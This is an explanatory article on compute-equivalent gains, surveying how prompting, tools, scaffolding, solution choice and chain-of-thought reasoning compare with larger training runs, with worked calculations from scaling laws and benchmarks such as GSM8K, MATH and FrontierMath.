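# Compute-equivalent gains: measuring prompting, sampling and scaffolding against larger training runs

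## Two ways to get a better answer: train a larger model or use a finished one differently

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes each next token from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set those parameters in an expensive training run over a huge body of text, then run the finished model as often as they like. Anyone who wants better answers can train a larger model on more text or use the existing model differently, for example by asking it to reason in steps, giving it a calculator, or generating a hundred answers and picking one.

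In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure improvements that don't require training a larger model. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the original model to perform as well as the improved one. They estimated it from published results, without running new experiments, and it was above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed.

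### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. It is a count of operations and not a speed, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes care to point out, since chip makers quote operations per second under almost the same abbreviation. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a rule of thumb gives the total:

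C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because it needs two derivatives at every layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass back to the previous layer, and each takes as much computation as the original multiplication (*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*).

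Running a finished model requires only the forward pass. Its inference compute, the arithmetic done each time someone runs it, is therefore about 2 × N per token read or written.

In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Writing one token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so a 200-token solution to a math problem takes 2.8 × 10¹³, and the training run used as much compute as some 21 billion such solutions. Sampling a hundred solutions to get a better answer to one question takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, about one part in 200 million of the original training run. Training a successor with ten times the compute takes 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations before the new model answers anything. Sampling therefore uses far less compute for a single question, but its advantage shrinks for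 a company that answers billions of them, because the hundredfold sampling is repeated for every question while the training run happens only once.

Both rules of thumb ignore the work of comparing tokens with one another (the "attention" step), which grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention starts to dominate the training compute of a large model when the text reaches around 64,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, N should count only the parameters each token uses. Neither correction makes much difference for a school word problem given to a model like Chinchilla.

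### What a larger training run buys

Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of models and recorded the loss of each one, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or compute grew. For compute, provided the size of the model suited the budget, the curve was

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

This is a power law, and regularities of this sort are called scaling laws. An exponent of 0.050 means that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The trend held over more than a millionfold range, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

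The curve is predictable, so one can estimate how much larger a training run would have to be to reach a given level without running it. Improvement depends on how many times more compute a developer uses, which is why a compute-equivalent gain is expressed as a multiple and not a number of operations. Because loss is not a test score, Davidson and colleagues rely on the broader finding that models trained with more compute also tend to do better across a wide range of tasks.

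All this assumes that the developer spends the compute well. Since C is about 6ND, the same budget can pay for a big model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split that gives the best performance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find that split, and one of their three methods fitted the loss with a formula:

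L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on too little data. For a fixed amount of training compute, reducing one of these two terms increases the other, and the best model is the one that minimizes their sum.

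Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times the data. Training makes smaller adjustments to the model over time, following a schedule, and the earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length. This made training on less data look worse than it was, which Hoffmann and colleagues believed explained much of the disagreement.

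DeepMind tested this result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. This is only one pair of models at full scale, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged, but it shows that two models can have the same training compute and quite different abilities. "Five times the training compute" therefore means little without specifying that the compute is spent optimally. Many older models were not trained that way. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the optimal amount for a model of that size is about 3.7 trillion. This makes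 gains measured against GPT-3 hard to interpret as multiples of training compute.

### Improving a model that already exists

A post-training enhancement is any technique applied after initial training that improves a model's performance at a small fraction of the training cost. Davidson and colleagues sorted the ones they found into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data.

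Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a translation system, a question-answering system and a calendar through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, targeted set of examples. Prompting changes the input text and leaves the parameters alone, for instance by placing a few solved problems before the question or asking the model to think step by step. Scaffolding is a program around the model that breaks a job into parts, hands them to separate copies of the model, stores notes and determines which call comes next.

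Solution choice means generating several candidate answers and selecting among them. In one surveyed case, a verifier (a model trained to estimate whether a solution is right) rates 100 attempts at a math problem, and the system submits the top-rated one. Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning, such as a carefully cleaned collection of scientific text or detailed explanations that a large model writes for a smaller one to learn from.

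These types overlap. A scaffold often generates many candidate answers too, and researchers combine techniques, for example by fine-tuning on cleaned data and then taking a majority vote among the answers. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and prompting needs no extra training. Some techniques left the compute needed to run the model unchanged, while others multiplied it by about a hundred.

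The benefits are harder to compare. Suppose one technique adds ten points on a math test, another adds ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and a third lowers a model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) by 10 percent. These figures don't show which improvement is largest. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and almost nothing on a test that asks for a number. Some tests have mostly easy questions and others have mostly very hard ones, and perplexity doesn't measure the share of correct answers. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as a common unit because more of it improves performance on nearly everything. They warned against reading too much into the conversion. A technique worth five times the compute on one benchmark may be less useful overall than a training run five times larger, because the larger run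 helps with many kinds of tasks, while giving a model a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

### Why math word problems became the testbed

Much of the evidence on these techniques comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Cobbe and colleagues held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. People wrote the problems, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? (4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each.) Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in the set.

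Multi-step problems with numerical answers are well suited to testing these techniques. A program can mark thousands of attempts without a human reading any of them, although it also passes solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. A mistake in one step usually ruins the rest. If a model got each step right 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve an eight-step problem correctly only 43 percent of the time. That leaves a lot of room for techniques that catch mistakes or outvote them.

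Most important for compute-equivalent gains, researchers had tested families of models with the same design but different sizes on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on GSM8K and drew a line through the scores. Extending the line far beyond the data suggested that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 percent of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They called the extrapolation naive, and later models passed 80 percent at a tiny fraction of that size. But a curve of score against size is still what one needs to estimate how much scaling a given technique is worth.

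MATH, a set of competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, serves the same purpose at a higher level. Cobbe and colleagues described it as larger and significantly more complex than GSM8K, and said its difficulty made it hard to measure progress with the models of the day.

Neither test is now much use for comparing the best models. By 2025 leading systems answered about 95 percent of GSM8K correctly, and researchers commonly blamed much of the remainder on ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GSM8K and MATH were already poor at separating the top models in late 2024. A test is of little use for calculating a gain when scores are near its ceiling, because neither a better technique nor a larger training run can raise them by much. The GSM8K figures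 in this literature therefore describe weaker and mostly older models, and the same multiples may not hold for current ones.

The research organization Epoch AI created FrontierMath in response to this crowding at the top. Its problems are original, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours, while the hardest take several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code within a budget of one million tokens, and it must submit a short program that returns the answer, so marking is still automatic. Tiers 1 to 3 hold 295 problems, ranging from hard undergraduate exercises to questions a beginning doctoral student might explore, and Tier 4 holds 43 research-level problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a revised version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the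 problems.

Scores on FrontierMath also neared the maximum quickly. Leading models solved under 2 percent of it at its launch in November 2024, and the best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent when that tier appeared in July 2025, 量子位 reported. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6 percent.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must supply a computer-checkable proof or disproof for each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra outside the benchmark's rules, using larger budgets and varying agent set-ups, and the number of problems solved at least once rose to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with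 roughly $20,000 for the official run. Budget, set-up and number of tries all changed together, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the three extra solutions.

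## How a compute-equivalent gain is calculated

Davidson and colleagues calculate a compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, on some test without the technique.
2. Measure the score, p*, of a model trained with the same compute when it uses the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model would reach p* without the technique.
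4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

All the training should be compute-optimal, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that can produce those scores. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ operations solves 40 percent of a set of math problems, and 52 percent when it reasons in steps. If a model of the same design would need 6 × 10²³ training operations to solve 52 percent without reasoning in steps, then reasoning in steps has a gain of 6. The extra compute in step 3 is used for more general training, not for practice on problems like those in the test, which could raise the score with far less compute. The result applies to one family of models, because scores rise with compute at different rates for different designs.

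Steps 1 and 2 only require running tests. Step 3 is harder, because nobody may have trained the larger model.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) had already used training compute to measure performance. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One of the paper's test cases was StarPilot, a shooting game that gives one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. A player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so equal steps in score don't represent equal steps in ability. The paper replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute needed to train a model of any size in a given family to that score.

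A compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C, where C′ is the intrinsic performance for the enhanced model's score and C is the intrinsic performance for the plain model's score. In principle, this ratio doesn't depend on the test's units. Squaring every score, for example, would keep the models in the same order and leave C′/C unchanged.

### Lower bounds from pairs of models

Working from published scores, Davidson and colleagues could often calculate only a lower bound. They looked for a small model that used the technique and outperformed a larger model that didn't. If scores rise with compute, a plain model would then need even more compute than the larger one had, so

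CEG > C(larger plain model) / C(smaller enhanced model)

For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model without one on GSM8K. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Ideally, the two models have the same architecture and training method and differ only in size, data and the technique being measured. When the smaller model with the technique scored slightly below the larger one, Davidson and colleagues used the compute ratio as a rough estimate of the gain instead of a lower bound.

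This method needs no assumption about the shape of the scaling curve, but the possible answers depend on which models a developer trained. Google's PaLM family came in three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), all trained on the same number of tokens, so the compute ratios between them are about 8, 9 and 67. A comparison within the family can give only these ratios. A technique equivalent to 50 times the compute would show up as "more than 9".

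Where a benchmark offered several suitable pairs, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest ratio. This is sensible if a technique's gain is the same at every scale, because the highest of several lower bounds is the most informative. If the gain varies with scale, the rule favours the model size at which the technique looks best. Their choice of baseline was more conservative. When a source reported several plain systems, they compared the technique with the best of them.

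### Reading the gain off a fitted curve

When researchers have tested plain models at three or more scales, and a simple curve fits the scores, Davidson and colleagues can estimate the gain directly. Call the curve f, so that f(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C. Running the curve backwards, f⁻¹(P) is the compute a plain model needs to score P. If an enhanced model trained with compute C scores P, then

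CEG = f⁻¹(P) / C

The simplest curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, where every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, b. If a technique adds Δ points to a model on that line, the formula becomes

CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

The slope b is in the exponent, so it has a very large effect on the answer. Take a technique that adds 12 points:

| Points added by ten times the training compute | Gain from a 12-point improvement |
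|---|---|
| 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |

The technique helps equally in every row. The gain rises down the table only because a larger training run helps less with each row. A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that a technique is very good, or that scaling barely helps on the test.

Small errors in the slope also matter much more when the curve is shallow. A one-point error in either direction puts the estimated gain between 5.6 and 7.2 if the true slope is 15, but between 100 and 1,000 if it is 5.

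In one comparison of verifiers in the survey, a model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher, so an 8-point improvement from better verifier training was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, an agent program called LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier one. Davidson and colleagues had only two models to extrapolate from, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 15 points apart. They estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times the compute, which gave a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They called this very uncertain. If the two models had scored 20 points apart, the gain would have been about 90.

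The most extreme figure is for Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. A straight-line fit put the combined gain from that training and majority voting at 1.2 million on MATH and 6 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the Minerva estimates were implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong shape. A very large gain may also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which uses the same method with an S-shaped curve, points out that there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

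An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, makes more sense for test scores, which must lie between 0 and 100 percent. But no simple curve will help if scores don't improve steadily with scale. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, Davidson and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter model did worse than a 52-billion-parameter one. The fitted line sloped downward, and the formula gave chain of thought a gain of 0.05, equivalent to cutting training compute by 95 percent. They dismissed this result as meaningless.

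Irregular results like this are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models of many sizes, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful. Results on the same task could also differ between research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against the models' prediction loss, not compute, but loss falls smoothly as compute increases, so plots against compute should show the same irregularities. Three model sizes are too few to tell most of these patterns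 apart.

One remedy is to use many more models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 public models from 21 families. They put the models on one scale by estimating how much training compute Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match each one, a measure close to Hilton and colleagues' intrinsic performance. They then fitted separate S-shaped curves to GSM8K scores with and without chain of thought, and with a vote among five answers. Curves fitted to the 47 models with the least training compute predicted the scores of the other 30 well. The benefit of chain of thought grew more with scale than the benefit of voting did.

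### Why the gain depends on the size of the model

If a technique is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, it shifts the whole curve of score against compute sideways, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains for improvements in training. If it makes the curve steeper, the gain varies with scale.

For example, suppose plain models score 40 + 15x on a test and models using a technique score 46 + 25x, where x = log₁₀(C/C₀) is the number of tenfold increases in compute C over a starting model's compute C₀. At x = 0, the model using the technique scores 46. A plain model reaches 46 when 15x = 6, or x = 0.4, so the gain is 10^0.4, or about 2.5. At x = 1, the model using the technique scores 71. A plain model reaches 71 at x = 2.07, so the gain is 10^1.07, or about 12.

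One could also define the gain as the factor by which the technique reduces the training compute needed to reach a given score. A plain model scores 40 at x = 0, and an enhanced model reaches the same score at x = −0.24, with 1.7 times less compute. Davidson and colleagues consider this definition equally valid but don't use it.

| Training compute | Plain score | Enhanced score | CEG | Compute saved at equal score |
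|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × C₀ | 31 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| C₀ | 40 | 46 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 × C₀ | 55 | 71 | 12 | 4.4 |

Both definitions start from the same gap in points. The compute-equivalent gain converts this gap into compute using the slope of the plain curve, while the saving uses the slope of the enhanced curve. The two measures are equal only when the curves are parallel. In this example, the technique doesn't help a model with a quarter of the starting compute and would harm a smaller one, so someone who tested it only on small models would conclude that it didn't work.

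*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing the single number with a function that gives the compute saved at each scale. The paper studied changes in how models are built and trained, not post-training enhancements, but the measurement problem is the same. It compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of prediction accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. If one design levels off before it reaches the chosen level, no amount of compute is enough and the function has no value there.

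These experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and extending the curves to large models is risky. When Gundlach and colleagues projected all the improvements they studied to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimated that together these reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent gave factors from 485 to 35,860. Davidson and colleagues reported each gain only at the scale where the original researchers had tested the technique.

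Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same period stays constant at about a factor of two. For post-training enhancements, the gain similarly depends on whether the "plain" model answers with no help or already uses the best methods available.

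Multiplying separate gains together can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from each change between the LSTM and a modern Transformer separately, and the product of those gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining post-training enhancements also gives diminishing returns, but had too little data to check.

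### Costs and breadth

The formula includes only training compute, not the compute used to run the model. A technique that multiplies the compute needed for each answer by a hundred can have the same gain as one that needs no extra compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore also report the one-time compute for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and the new inference compute, as a multiple of the old.

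For example, the training data for the GSM8K verifier consisted of 100 attempted solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. That is 150 million tokens, or 0.05 percent of the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. At run time, the system writes 100 solutions and rates all of them, so it uses an estimated 200 times as much compute as generating a single answer.

The calculation leaves out human labor. For one verifier, people labeled 800,000 reasoning steps. Even at five seconds a step, that is over 1,100 hours of work, though training the verifier used about 0.001 percent of the original compute.

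The gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings to make it follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 when they measured human preference for its answers, but found no gain on many standard language tests. They considered the large figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers people prefer. The figure also comes from multiplying a gain of 30 from the demonstrations by a gain of 130 from the ratings, which is valid only if the demonstrations would produce as large a gain in a much bigger model.

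### What the survey found

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some were above 20. Davidson and colleagues give 5 to 30 as the typical range on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and at most about 10 percent. Techniques with higher gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or at run time.

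Two scaffolding methods have no estimate because there was too little data. Other scaffolds have none because they let a model do things that a bare language model can't, such as run experiments with laboratory equipment. No amount of extra training compute would let the bare model do the same, so C′ doesn't exist.

Davidson and colleagues list several reasons to distrust individual figures. They took each estimate from a single publication by the technique's developers, who had an incentive to choose tests on which it did well. Researchers are also more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good, and the gain can't be calculated without such a comparison. In two of the 13 estimates, the models came from different families, so differences in architecture or training data may account for part of the result.

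Like GPT-3, the largest version of PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so it performed worse than its training compute should have allowed. This makes scaling look less effective than it is and makes the technique look more effective than it is. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain of thought using models they expected to be better trained, and most of the gains were much smaller.

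They reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate, and that together the figures show cheap techniques can match a training run one or two orders of magnitude larger. Aggregating works well against random error, which tends to average out, but less well against the choice of favorable tests, which pushes nearly every estimate upward. The use of lower bounds pushes many estimates down, but nobody knows whether the two effects are of similar size. The survey is good evidence that these techniques can be worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on tests that suit them. It gives much less reason to expect a gain of 5 on a test chosen by someone else.

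Controlled experiments would settle more of this. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing one family of compute-optimal models with and without each technique, on benchmarks chosen in advance. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey into a forecast for SaferAI, which works on risk assessment, and found the existing data insufficient. They also called for experiments, but preferred to measure performance directly on tests of dangerous capabilities rather than use the compute-equivalent gain.

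## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The best-known version comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google. Their prompt contains a few solved problems, followed by the one the model has to solve. Each solved problem shows the working between the question and the answer, which ordinary few-shot prompting leaves out.

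In one solved example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt includes only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question: if a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, how many does it have? With the ordinary prompt, the model gave only a wrong answer, 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

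When a prompt contains several worked solutions, the model's most likely continuation is another worked solution. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such solutions by hand and used them for four of their five sets of math word problems.

### Why written steps help

A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed sequence of layers. If it answers the apple question directly, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in the single pass that produces the answer. If it writes out the steps, one pass produces the 3, which becomes part of the text, and a later pass only has to add 6. Each written token therefore adds a round of computation that can build on the earlier results stored in the text, and longer problems get more rounds.

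Extra computation doesn't help by itself. Wei and colleagues tried a prompt that made the model write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. With this prompt, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.4 percent of GSM8K, compared with 6.5 percent when it answered directly and 14.3 percent with written reasoning. When the reasoning came after the answer, the score was 6.1 percent. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found no improvement when dots replaced the reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests, even with as many dots as the longest chain of thought had tokens. Dots give the model more positions to compute over but don't carry a result from one step to the next.

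Prompting LaMDA to write only an equation before its answer didn't help on GSM8K, where it solved 5.4 percent of problems, but did help on problems with only one or two steps. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard for a model to translate directly into an equation.

### The original results

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 4.9 to 4.1 percent, but raised the 62-billion model's from 9.6 to 29.9 percent and the 540-billion model's from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. The largest model narrowly beat the previous record of 55 percent, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier.

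Every LaMDA and GPT-3 model with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K with chain of thought than without it. These models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique only helps at around 100 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the gain they reported for PaLM-62B. They also read 45 of that model's wrong answers. It had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. PaLM-540B got many of these problems right.

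The benefit also depended on how many steps a problem required. On the single-operation subset of MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems, PaLM-540B scored 94.1 percent with or without chain of thought. On the subset that needs several operations, chain of thought raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

### From points to training compute

PaLM-62B with chain of thought beat PaLM-540B without it on both GSM8K (29.9 to 17.9 percent) and MAWPS (80.3 to 79.2 percent). PaLM-540B took 8.7 times as much compute to train (540/62), so Davidson and colleagues put the lower bound on the gain at about 9 for both tests.

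Their highest figure comes from a task in which the model joins the last letters of two words, so that "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya". PaLM-8B with chain of thought scored over 18 percent, while PaLM-540B without it scored 7.6 percent, so the gain is more than the ratio of the model sizes, 540/8, or about 67. The figure is so high mainly because a larger training run hardly helped on this task. Without chain of thought, PaLM-540B scored only five points higher than PaLM-8B.

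For a rougher but more detailed picture than pairs of models can give, one can draw a straight line through the plain scores of PaLM-62B and PaLM-540B, against the logarithm of compute, and read off the gain for PaLM-62B:

| Test | 62B, plain | 62B, chain of thought | 540B, plain | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (is this sentence plausible?) | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | 250 |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | 200 |
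| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 10 |
| Date calculations | 29.8 | 44.7 | 49.0 | 5 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no puzzles) | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 2.9 |
| SayCan (planning for a robot) | 65.8 | 70.0 | 80.8 | 1.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 1.7 |
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | 0.9 |

The top two gains are extrapolated far beyond the largest PaLM model and shouldn't be taken literally. Chain of thought was worth less than a doubling of compute on four of the nine tests, including two made up of math word problems. Even the two tests with a published gain of "about 9" look quite different from each other.

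Wei and colleagues expected chain of thought to help most when a task is hard and takes several steps, when the model is large, and when scores rise slowly with scale. A slow rise also inflates the compute-equivalent gain, so the technique tends to do best on the tests that inflate this measure most.

Chain of thought adds no training compute, but the model has to write more for each answer. Davidson and colleagues compared the reasoning in the example prompts with the bare answers and estimated that chain of thought raises inference compute by up to a factor of 10. At that upper limit, PaLM-62B with chain of thought uses slightly more compute per answer than PaLM-540B without it, since 10 × 62 is more than 540. The ninefold saving is then entirely in training compute.

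### The undertrained baseline

The main objection to these figures is that PaLM-540B was undertrained. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, which is about 13 per parameter for PaLM-62B and only 1.4 for PaLM-540B. At Chinchilla's ratio, PaLM-540B's training compute could have trained a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. That model would probably have scored higher than PaLM-540B on these tests without chain of thought, so matching PaLM-62B with chain of thought might take less than 8.7 times PaLM-62B's training compute.

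This matters more for MAWPS than for GSM8K. On MAWPS, PaLM-62B scored only 1.1 points above the baseline, so a slightly stronger baseline would have scored higher. On GSM8K the difference was 12 points, almost as much as PaLM without chain-of-thought prompting improved between 8 and 540 billion parameters. The compute-equivalent gain of 9 on GSM8K could therefore hold even against a much stronger baseline.

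The estimate for the letter task also has an error in the other direction. PaLM-8B was trained on 98 tokens per parameter, far more than optimal, so the same compute, better allocated, would have produced a stronger small model. Davidson and colleagues note that overtraining the small model makes the gain look too low.

To avoid undertrained models, Davidson and colleagues based their second estimate on Anthropic chat models from Lanham and colleagues' study, which appeared well after the Chinchilla result. They drew a line through the plain scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters and calculated the gain for the 52-billion model:

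| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 1.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.3 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 1.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.05 |

The AQuA figure is meaningless because it comes from the downward-sloping line. But chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's AQuA score from 28 to 43 percent, the biggest improvement on any of the eight tests. The HellaSwag figure is also doubtful, because chain of thought lowered the same model's score by 4.7 points.

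For the second estimate, Davidson and colleagues had no token counts for these models, so they assumed that both sizes were trained on the same amount of text. If so, the two models can't both have been compute-optimal. If Anthropic instead increased the text in proportion to model size, training compute grew with the square of the size, and each gain has to be squared. That gives 1.4 to 4 on the seven usable tests, still well below 9.

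Davidson and colleagues attribute the drop to less mathematical tests and better-trained models, but don't say how much each contributes. The PaLM scores suggest that the choice of tests explains most of the drop. With the same undertrained models, the straight-line gain falls from 200 on GSM8K to 2.9 on StrategyQA and 1.6 on CSQA, close to the second estimate. The effect of better training on the GSM8K figure is unknown, because the only math test in the second estimate was AQuA. Measuring it would require GSM8K scores, with and without chain of thought, from a family of compute-optimal models.

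### What the prompt adds to current models

In 2022, models usually reasoned in steps only when prompted to. Many now do so by default because developers train them to. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton business school, measured what an explicit request still adds. Eight models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. For models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised the average score modestly but made the answers less consistent. For reasoning models, it barely changed accuracy, and the answers took 20 to 80 percent longer. A newsletter article, *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), puts the improvement at 2.9 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1 percent for o4-mini.

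A small improvement from chain-of-thought prompting could mean that written reasoning no longer helps much, or that the models were reasoning without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated these explanations by comparing step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, they asked for the final answer without any working. For a "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

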